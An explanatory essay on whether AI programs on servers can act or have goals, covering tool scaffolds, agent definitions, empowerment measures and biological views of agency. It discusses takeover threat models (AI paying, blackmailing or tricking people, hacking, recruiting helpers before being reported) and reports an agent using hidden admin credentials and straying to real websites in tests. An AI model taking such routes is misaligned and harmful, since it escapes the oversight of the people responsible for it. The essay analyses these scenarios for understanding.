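# Can an AI that runs on servers have goals or act in the world?

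## What acting, modelling and wanting mean for a program on a server

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that run on servers, which are computers in data centres that answer requests over a network. Each chatbot is built around a language model, a program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a program can act in the world or have goals. These questions have become practical because companies now connect language models to email, files, databases and web browsers. People who disagree about the answers often mean different things by "act", "model" and "want".

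### The everyday argument

A common argument settles both questions at once:

1. An AI system is nothing but computation.
2. Computation stays inside the machine that performs it.
3. So an AI system cannot do anything in the world.
4. So an AI system cannot want anything either.

The step from line 2 to line 3 depends on what "stays inside" means. Transistors switch inside the server, but the resulting text travels to a screen, so anyone who accepts line 3 has to hold that whatever happens next is the reader's doing. Line 4 needs another premise, because a completely paralysed person can want a glass of water and do nothing to get it. Some defenders of the argument add that wanting requires a living body with needs, and others add that a machine's goals always belong to the people who build and use it.

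The argument also conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether the system's outputs have effects, whether the system selects its outputs for their effects, and whether it has goals of its own.

A navigation app might send drivers down a side street until the street jams. The jam is an effect of the app's output because the output caused it, whether or not anything chose the output for that purpose. If the app recommended the street only because its records showed little traffic there, nothing selected the recommendation in order to fill the street. But if the city has the app compare how each possible route would shift traffic, so that a hospital entrance stays clear, the app selects outputs because of the effects it predicts. An output selected in that way is an action. Whether the app wants the entrance clear is a separate question. The city wants it clear, but a critic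 can say that the app has no stake in the result.

### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes a text, other software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the model calculates p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), a probability for every token that could come next. A small program called the sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The longer text then goes through the model again. Chatbots write all their text this way, and the standard name for the repetition is autoregression (Milička, 2024, *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*).

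Some tokens don't stand for any word. In OpenAI's documentation of its "harmony" response format, token 200006 marks the start of a message and token 200002 is the signal for the surrounding software to stop sampling. Others mark the parts of a request to another program. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one run, which limits how long the text can grow. The window has to hold both the input and the output, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains.

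The probabilities come from training, which compares the model's prediction at each position in a large body of text with the token that came next, and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. Developers often train further on whole tasks. Anthropic's *How tool use works* reports that the company optimised its model Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tools. Such training makes the tokens in successful runs more probable. One of the main disputes is whether a model trained this way selects its outputs for their effects or only imitates text in which someone did.

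Without other software around it, a language model turns numbers into numbers. Milička contrasts it with a thermostat, which has a sensor and a switch that connect it to the room it heats. The model alone has no such interface, so Milička argues that it has no agency in the sense used in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Usually a person provides the interface by describing the situation to the model and acting on its answer. Milička adds that some systems now access computers and the internet without a human in between.

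### From text to commands

A scaffold makes this possible. It is ordinary code that feeds inputs to a language model and carries out the commands the model writes. In the procedure Anthropic describes, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. A tool might search a database, write a file or send an email. When the model's output contains a tool request in the agreed form, sampling stops. The scaffold reads the tool's name and inputs from the text, runs the operation and puts the result in a new message. It then sends the whole conversation, including the request and the result, back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

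"The model never runs anything on its own", Anthropic writes. It can describe sending an email, but only a tool can send one. Most tools run on the developer's machines, and a few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's. No person has to step in between one tool request and the next. OpenAI notes that its coding agent, Codex, could make hundreds of tool calls after a single message from the user.

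The list of tools determines what the system can do and, as Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, what it can find out, because information about the outside world reaches the model through the results of tool calls. The actions available to a system in a given situation are called its affordances. A developer can change them in an afternoon by adding or removing a tool, without changing the model.

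### One purchase order

*Agents and Environments*, a textbook chapter by Poole and Mackworth (2023), describes a program that keeps a household supplied with toilet paper. It receives the current price and the number of rolls in stock, and outputs how many to order. One of its rules is to buy a dozen when fewer than a dozen remain. Suppose a language model takes over the job. A scaffold gives it the price and the current stock, which is nine rolls, and a tool lets it place orders with an online supplier.

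The scaffold sends the model a text containing the household's standing instruction, the figures and the description of the ordering tool. The model starts writing a request to the tool. For the quantity, it gives a probability of, say, 0.9 to "12" and 0.06 to "24", and the sampler draws "12". The request has not yet affected anything outside the server. If anything selected twelve rolls, it did so at this step, and there are several candidates. The model made "12" likely. The sampler drew it, but could have drawn another number. Milička would separate the model from the character that its text portrays, here a careful household assistant, and would attribute anything like agency to the character. The household also contributed, by writing the instruction that made twelve a sensible number.

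Next, the scaffold finds the request, reads the quantity and sends a message to the supplier. The scaffold is an actuator, which is any device, program or person that turns an output into a change in the world. It doesn't compare alternatives, so unless a programmer has built in a limit, it will pass on an order for 1,200 rolls just as it would an order for 12.

The supplier's server checks the price, charges the household's card and adds a line to a list of boxes to fetch. This program also follows rules that somebody wrote, but the household now has less money. The order can also fail at this stage. Poole and Mackworth stress that a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10 may not result in a purchase, because the message may get lost, the store may have run out, or the price may have changed.

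A warehouse worker reads the line on a handheld screen, takes a box from a shelf and puts it on a cart. This is the first time anything heavy moves. The worker is clearly acting, but the worker's aim is to get through the list, without knowing who wanted the paper or why they wanted twelve rolls.

A person who orders paper by telephone doesn't lift any boxes, but we still say that the caller bought it. So defenders of the everyday argument can't show that the model did nothing just by pointing to what the people in this chain did. They need to find a difference at the start of the chain, in how the number twelve came about. Their opponents need to show that the model's part in producing that number was enough like the caller's.

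### What textbooks and laws count as an agent

Computer scientists mostly use the word "agent" broadly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything one can regard as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A person's eyes and a robot's cameras are sensors, and a person's hands and a robot's motors are actuators. A software agent takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. By this definition, both the scaffolded model that orders paper and a chatbot that only shows text are agents.

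Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They also define an agent as "architecture + program", where the architecture is the computing device together with its sensors and actuators. A program that recommends walking, for example, needs an architecture with legs. In their terms, a language model alone is at most the program part of an agent.

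Textbooks and lecture notes disagree about whether a system that only gives advice is an agent. Russell and Norvig include a medical diagnosis system among their examples of agents and count its display of questions, diagnoses and treatments as its actuators. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, in their 2013 lecture slides *COMP310 Chapter 2*, say that agents act, whereas MYCIN, an expert system for blood diseases, gets all its information by questioning the user and does not operate on patients. Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* counts the advice-giving computer and the human who carries out its advice as a single agent. All three describe much the same kind of machine but differ over where the agent ends and its environment begins. Writers on embedded agents, which are inside their environment and made of the same stuff, doubt that anyone can draw that line cleanly.

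Philosophers usually require more of an agent than sensors and actuators. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, observe that an electric door and a human both interact with their surroundings, but only the human has a say in how. In the philosophical sense, at least some of what an agent does is up to the agent. Scratching the couch can be up to a cat, but shedding hair is not. Exploring does not seem to be up to a Mars rover. Much of the dispute over AI agents comes from switching between the engineering and philosophical senses, so that when an engineer accurately says a company has deployed an agent, it sounds like a claim about the program's free will.

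Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system partly by its outputs: predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition does not use the word "agent". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same phrase about influencing environments in its definition. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take the phrase to mean that AI systems "are not passive", and count digital spaces, data flows and other software among "virtual environments".

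This legal test concerns the effects of a system's outputs and does not require that the system choose outputs for those effects. The European Commission gives a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves as an example of traditional software that may fall outside the definition, because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. Yet such a program compares moves by the positions they lead to, which is a clear case of choosing outputs for their effects.

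The guidelines also distinguish recommendations from decisions. If a person must approve the purchase order for the twelve rolls before it goes out, the system has produced a recommendation. If the scaffold sends the order automatically, the output is a decision, even though the model's calculation is the same.

### World models, goals and loops

A world model is internal structure that a system can use to predict what happens outside it, including what would happen if something were different. Russell and Norvig divide the knowledge in a world model into how the world changes on its own and how the agent's actions change it. For example, an automated taxi needs to predict that an overtaking car will soon be closer and that turning the wheel clockwise takes the taxi to the right. Researchers disagree about how little structure is enough. Milička credits a thermostat with a simple world model,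 in which switching on the heating raises the temperature. Miehling and colleagues say that a thermostat has none, because the relation between switch and temperature lies in the design of the device and the physics of the room.

A goal, in the textbook sense, is information about which situations are desirable. Even with complete information about the roads, a taxi at a junction has no basis for turning left or right until it has a destination. Russell and Norvig contrast two taxis that brake when the car in front does. One follows a built-in rule to brake when it detects brake lights. The other predicts that the car ahead will slow down, and brakes to avoid hitting it. They look the same from outside until conditions change. In rain, the second taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour adjusts, while someone would have to rewrite many of the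 first taxi's rules.

Miehling and colleagues adopt a causal definition from earlier work that is also based on that kind of adjustment. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its behaviour if it knew that its behaviour affected the world differently. They add that a system can be free to choose its means while someone else sets its ends, as when a taxi picks the route to the destination its passenger has chosen.

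It is harder to say when a goal is a system's own. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from the purpose its provider intends it for, and it allows for implicit objectives, which nobody wrote down and which an observer deduces from the system's behaviour. Objectives and intended purpose can differ even in a simple example. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning robot whose designer wants a clean floor and scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can maximise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer did not want this, and the main views of goals disagree on questions like whether the robot did.

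Engineers also distinguish systems by whether the results of their outputs come back to them. A sprinkler on a timer runs in an open loop because it waters the lawn at six whether or not it is raining. A thermostat runs in a closed loop because the warmth it causes reaches its sensor and changes what it does next. A language model that answers one question and stops is in an open loop with respect to the world, even though each token it produces feeds back into the text. A user closes the loop manually by writing back that the advice failed, and a scaffold closes it automatically by returning the result of every tool call. In the household with nine rolls left, the stock count closes the loop. When the box arrives, the count rises to about twenty-one and the model's next output contains no order. If the box never arrives, the count keeps falling and the same instruction leads to a second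 order.

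## Two views of how far a system's outputs limit its effects

A scaffolded model can buy toilet paper because a supplier's server, a payment system and a warehouse worker process and fulfil the order. Both sides of the dispute accept this, but they disagree about how much a system can do through such arrangements. One view is that a system on a server is limited by its outputs and by the pace of the world beyond them, however intelligent it becomes. The other is that a sufficiently intelligent system needs only one ordinary output channel, such as a chat window or an email account, because it can act through people, money, software and robots.

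### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the first view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power", in a passage quoted by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is the ability to modify one's environment. A better model might choose a better number of rolls to order, but the supplier still wouldn't deliver on a Sunday.

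Later in 2025 they restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They see a long causal chain between a gain in capability and a change in society. A company has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations or laws may have to change. Each step can happen only so fast. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

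Such figures go out of date quickly, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a laboratory breakthrough wouldn't be evidence against their view. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", and a system can't remove an external limit by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make this partly a recommendation. Someone could agree that institutions should maintain these limits but doubt that they will.

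*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides mostly talk past each other. Their critics care most about whether AI will speed up its own improvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the external bottlenecks would remain even if it did. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself this way. They continued to apply the framework in 2026, to fields including legal services and software engineering, according to their list of essays, *at a glance*.

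Their evidence is about how fast professions and economies change on average, and that average can be slow even if some effects are fast. They distinguish deployment, which is now nearly instant, from diffusion, which takes years. A household can connect a model to its bank card on the day the feature comes out. If a system needs only the few thousand people who have already done so, slow adoption by everyone else doesn't delay it.

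### The genius and the cat

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski makes the case with a thought experiment in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words. Suppose the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and devote his career to feline motivation, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, his intelligence won't help. Cegłowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair. He replies that an AI would start out in the same position, "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

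He then considers a genius with a working body, Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could try force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do well in the fight. Groups can also fail against less intelligent animals, as Australian soldiers with machine guns did when they tried to kill emus in the 1930s. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the Hawking example in June 2026.

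But Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier. Cegłowski compares people to the cat, but an AI would also meet people who could act for it, like those around Hawking. His argument works best for aims that everyone resists and has little bearing on aims that need only one willing helper. Cegłowski himself jokes elsewhere in the talk that an AI might use its "hyperpersuasion" to get people to bring it brownies.

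He also doubts that a very different mind could "think like a human" any more than we can think like a cat. That was a fair worry in 2016, but language models learn from an enormous body of text that people wrote, and we have no comparable record from cats. Understanding people doesn't guarantee persuading them, however. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI could still get people to do things by paying them or making ordinary requests, since neither has to go against anyone's interests.

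I find more force in an argument that Cegłowski takes from *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy about castaways.

He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence lies in a civilisation's tools and culture. On this account, power depends on access to factories, suppliers and other people. The argument is therefore weaker for a system that has such access, for example through an internet connection and an account at a chip factory.

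### Grading efficacy

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems by efficacy, which is their ability to perceive and affect their environment. The grade depends on how much control the system has and how consequential the environment is. In a simulated environment, such as a game, someone can usually reset whatever happens. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs and act on them. In a physical environment, it moves material things without a human in between.

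| Environment | Can only observe | Little control | Moderate control | Near-total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, gets only E.1 because it changes nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3, and a Waymo driverless car E.4. The order has little to do with intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can move up or down the scale when a developer changes its tools or surroundings.

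Human mediation lowers the grade by exactly one step at every level of control above observation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as rough guides, and this step is very rough because it treats a doctor who examines the patient before following a chatbot's suggestion the same as a clerk who types in whatever the screen shows. None of the three environments fits the case where the supplier's server charges the household's card, which spends real money without a person deciding anything or an object moving. They place Claude with tools mainly in the mediated row, but note that its requests to other programs can shape the world more directly.

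### One ordinary channel

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the opposing view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six things an AI would have to master to take over the world. In Cegłowski's summary, these are intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system could use most of them by exchanging information, and none requires a body of its own. For example, a system that needed a factory could persuade the people who run one.

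Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers "so long as it can ...". They make this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. With direct access to the internet, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could also take control of robots, or a company might give it control voluntarily. They add that a superintelligent AI might need no more than a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

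On this view, people believe AIs are stuck in a box because they fail to imagine an AI being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. The full list of routes matters more than any single route, because blocking one leaves the others open.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OpenAI withdrawing ChatGPT-4o, a model that flattered its users. Many users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers. The model "wasn't even trying" to win supporters, Yudkowsky and Soares write, and they ask what a smart AI that did try could achieve. In the terms used so far, the protest was an effect of the model's outputs, and nothing suggests that it was an action. It shows that text from a server can move many people to put pressure on a company. The further claim that a system could rally people to a cause it chose assumes that aiming at a result makes it much easier to produce.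 That's plausible for causes people already like, but less so for causes they dislike.

The crime boss example also needs qualifying. A crime boss in prison can run an organisation through messages alone, but usually has a reputation, loyal associates and people outside who punish disobedience. A new AI system would have to acquire substitutes for these. Money could replace some of them, and unlike a prisoner, a program can hold thousands of conversations at once.

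### Counting what an output can choose

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, allows a more exact statement of what a channel limits. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used it to define empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent could have:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

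Here A is the system's output, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and p(a) is the probability with which the system produces each output. I(A; S′), the mutual information, is the number of bits that one of the two reveals about the other on average:

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)]

The sum runs over all outputs and all resulting states. In the original version, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reproduces, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is what the agent observes directly after those actions.

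Suppose the household's model can order a dozen rolls or none, and every order arrives. If it orders every day, its output never varies and the mutual information is zero. But if it ordered on half the days at random, the stock would show exactly what it had done, so its empowerment is 1 bit whether or not it ever behaves that way. If half the orders get lost at random, mutual information is highest when the model orders two times in five, and empowerment falls to log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. The introductory text *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure covers only potential influence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that it ranges from zero bits, when actions do nothing, to log₂ N bits, for perfect control over N outcomes.

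A system that chooses T times from |A| options can convey at most T × log₂|A| bits (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). One yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so ten carry at most 10 bits, enough to select one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 16,600 bits.

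Real channels carry fewer than 16,600 bits because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If a reader will only approve or reject a purchase, at most one bit reaches the supplier. A chain of intermediaries can carry no more information than the member that passes on the least. This limit supports the first view, since a system can't use ten yes/no answers to transmit the design of a machine that its readers have never seen, although it can direct them to one of 1,024 designs they already have.

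But the formula doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ. A "yes" carries at most one bit, whether it approves a $20 order or a $20 million order. Suppose the household gives its model two tools. One attaches a 1,000-token gift note to each delivery, and the supplier stores the notes but nobody reads them. The other answers yes or no to the question "Shall we sell the house?" The first tool offers up to 16,600 bits and the second offers one, yet the second can have the larger effect. Capacity limits how finely a system can choose among outcomes, but the effect of each choice depends on what people and machines have connected to it.

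Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about people who use an AI assistant. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives them vast influence over irrelevant details over one that lets them reach every goal they might have. Even if the outcome reveals the person's goal, they may not have reached it. If someone rewires a lift so that each button leads to a different wrong floor, an observer can still work out from the floor which button the passenger pressed, but a passenger who trusts the labels never reaches the floor they want.

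### What knowledge adds to control

Much of the second view rests on the idea that a system with few outputs could make up for it by knowing a great deal. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much knowledge can add. They measure control by the reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Controlling something takes more than reducing its entropy, they note, but nobody can hold a system in a chosen state without being able to do that. Their bound is:

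ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that a controller removes when it can observe the system first, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without observing. I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system's state X. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without observing.

In their example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it, like a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off and has a button that switches it. Pressing the button blindly leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the lamp has one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, it has about 0.53 bits of information. The lamp then ends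 up off 90% of the time, which removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. If the button could only turn the lamp off, the controller wouldn't need any information.

People who hold the first view take the bound as a warning that knowledge has no effect by itself. Knowing everything about chemistry doesn't help a system control the lamp, and even perfect knowledge of the lamp is useless without a button. How fast the world changes also matters. Touchette and Lloyd apply the bound to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller needs at least one new bit of measurement per step just to stop it from growing, and it can't get that bit by thinking faster between measurements.

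This doesn't refute the second view, because many buttons in the world work like an off switch. Someone can press "cancel all orders" without knowing what the orders are. The bound also has the same limitation as empowerment, in that it treats a lamp and a power station alike if each has two equally likely states. And it covers only a simple case. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd left to future work the controllers that exploit memory, learning and adaptation, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

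### Estimates for language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured something close to empowerment in working agents. They dropped the maximum from the formula and estimated the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow. To do this, they trained a network to pick out which later observation came from a given run, among distractors from other runs. Simply counting states wouldn't have worked, because a web page can describe one state in many different words. They compared how well the network did with and without the agent's actions as input. The more this information helped, the more influence the actions had.

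In a small grid puzzle, agents that reasoned in writing before each move scored 0.19 bits, compared with 0.01 for agents that didn't. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the scores closely tracked success at the tasks in three of four domains. The exceptions fit the mathematics, because those agents had influence over things that didn't matter to the task. One model scored high on a simulated copy of Reddit but failed its tasks because it went to real websites in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test that nearly every model failed, the smaller models scored higher because their invalid requests produced more varied error messages.

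In another experiment, Song and colleagues hid login details on a page of a simulated shop, and GPT-4o found and used them in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details gave the agent access to the shop's administration panel, but scored only 0.27 bits on average, which is very little information. Invalid attempts scored slightly below zero, which is possible only because the method is approximate.

The models in these experiments are well behind today's, so the sizes of the scores matter less than the pattern. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over the beliefs, decisions and actions of others, a limitation that testing newer models wouldn't fix. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on that kind of influence in their argument.

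### What each side must show about intermediaries

Kapoor argues on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield real-world power. This limits an AI's effects only if the people and institutions involved review its outputs and reject some of them. A supplier's server also stands between an AI and its effects, but it will pass on any order in the right format. The example of doctors supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because malpractice liability and professional codes give doctors reasons to check what a chatbot suggests. Defenders of the first view would have to show that checks like these cover the channels through which large effects could pass, and that people keep checking once the system has been right a thousand times in a row.

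Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs only one route to work, but that route requires intermediaries who will carry out an output with serious consequences, and a system that can predict what they will do. A willing helper is easier to find when the system can ask many people. If one person in 1,000 would agree to a strange paid errand, and each decides independently, a system that asks 5,000 people has a better than 99% chance of finding a helper. A plan that needs twenty helpers in succession is much harder. If each does the job with a probability of 90%, the whole plan works only about 12% of the time.

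Making more requests also increases the risk of exposure. If one in 1,000 people asked would report the request to someone able to stop the system, the same 5,000 requests have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one report. The second view then depends on the helper finishing the errand before anyone acts on that report.

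## The view that only living bodies have goals

Some philosophers and biologists think that no program has goals, even if it has large effects through a chat window, because only something that has to keep itself in existence can have them. People often support this view by saying that a server has no hands and never gets thirsty. The stronger arguments are that a living thing is always rebuilding itself, while a computer is not and so has nothing at stake.

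### Three conditions for agency

Most definitions of an agent rely on words like "action" and "goal", which are as hard to define as "agent" itself. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) criticizes many definitions for this, including the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. It proposes instead three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent.

An agent must be an individual, meaning that it separates itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to set its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A cell avoids this regress because it produces its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. Some critics reply that even a cell's boundary depends on how we describe it.

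An agent must also be the source of what it does. Supplying the energy can't be the test of this, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistics won't settle it either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for nearly the whole drop. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

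dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The agent and the environment play the same role in the equations for S and E, but not in the equation for p, where the agent's own state changes some of the conditions during some period T. For example, the diver's leg muscles end the contact with the ground, and from then on gravity drives the motion.

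Finally, an agent needs norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard that doesn't come from an observer. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of the tremor in their hands, but the tremor isn't an action, because it doesn't answer to any aim of theirs. *Defining Agency* applies the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
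|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium needs food to rebuild itself, so food is good for it whether or not anyone observes it. On this view, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down without the others. The network also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going.

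This definition doesn't mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

### Organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) makes the stricter claim that only living matter has agency. He writes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

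Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces the building blocks of proteins and membranes. Proteins fold and membranes assemble correctly only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by pumping substances through its membrane. These processes depend on one another, and for Jaeger, the goal of staying alive comes with this organisation, so nobody had to supply it. He grants that an algorithm can have a purpose and even choose between tasks, but thinks its purposes always come from a person who wrote the instructions or picked the training objective.

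Organisms also have no separate hardware and software. Engineers keep the two apart so that the same machine can run any program. A cell's DNA carries the code for the enzymes that the cell needs to read and copy that DNA. How a protein folds depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell, and isn't in the code. So nobody could take the "program" out of a cell and run it somewhere else.

The last difference is that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they have to work out what matters. Even a bacterium can tell food from poison. An algorithm runs in a "small world" made up of its code, data and computing environment, where every problem is already exactly defined.

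Jaeger thinks a robot body would change none of this. Engineers would have to provide the robot's sensors and motors and the rules that connect them to the software, whereas an organism grows its own. If the household's ordering system had wheels and an arm and fetched the toilet paper itself, he would still say that it didn't want anything. He expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. His objection therefore doesn't depend on the AI being confined to servers, and anyone who uses his conclusion to defend the everyday argument has to give up the idea that the missing body parts are the problem.

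Jaeger also predicts that algorithms will continue to need people to mediate their effects on the world. This prediction is separate from his argument about goals, and it is already wrong, because some scaffolds let AI systems place orders without a person in between.

### Wants and logic

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, starts from an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In *Teleology*, McShea imagines a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. The being correctly infers that the bear will knock it down and eat it. But no set of facts implies that it should mind, so it feels no fear and does nothing. *Machine wanting* (2013) applies the argument to computers and concludes that no machine that works by pure logic will ever want anything, because wants are physical things or events, not propositions.

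The argument is convincing that reasoning from facts alone can't produce a first want. But a computer is a physical thing too, and its next state depends on voltages as well as logic. Logic alone can't produce a purchase order either, yet the household's system places one. Similarly, a chess program doesn't deduce from the rules that it should try to win; a programmer builds that in. McShea needs a further argument to show that a preference someone built in isn't a want.

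McShea proposes that something pursuing a goal moves inside a larger "field" that guides it. A homing torpedo that drifts off course is still surrounded by the sound of the target ship, so it can correct itself. A person on the way to post a letter picks up the newspaper, takes a phone call and drives around a closed road, but the want persists and brings them back to the errand. McShea suggests that a want is a large-scale field in the brain that contains and directs the processes behind thought and movement.

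If McShea is right, a want needs a certain structure, but he concedes in *Machine wanting* that a program might imitate it. In goal-directed systems generally, one thing can contain another virtually rather than physically, so ordinary computers might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants. He suspects that the simulation would work better with physical containment and a new kind of hardware.

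McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, don't think that goals require life. They count a hurricane as goal-directed, and even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, though both far less so than a beetle. Someone can therefore accept the argument from logic without the argument from life, or the reverse.

### A library that talks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the 2009 conditions to ChatGPT and similar models. It finds that these models do not meet the one for individuality, because people and machines maintain them from outside. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the trained network, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

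Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the models also lack norms of their own, because the training objective came from outside and nothing happens to a model if it does badly. As evidence, they say that a model can find errors in its earlier output when someone asks, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence is the weakest part of their case, since it depends on how well models perform. Their conclusion could still hold without it, because a model that caught every mistake would still have nothing at stake.

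A language model partly meets the requirement that an agent be the source of its actions. A prompt starts the computation, which then runs passively to the next token. But each token becomes part of the next input, so the model's output helps determine what it does next. Scaffolds that add memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect.

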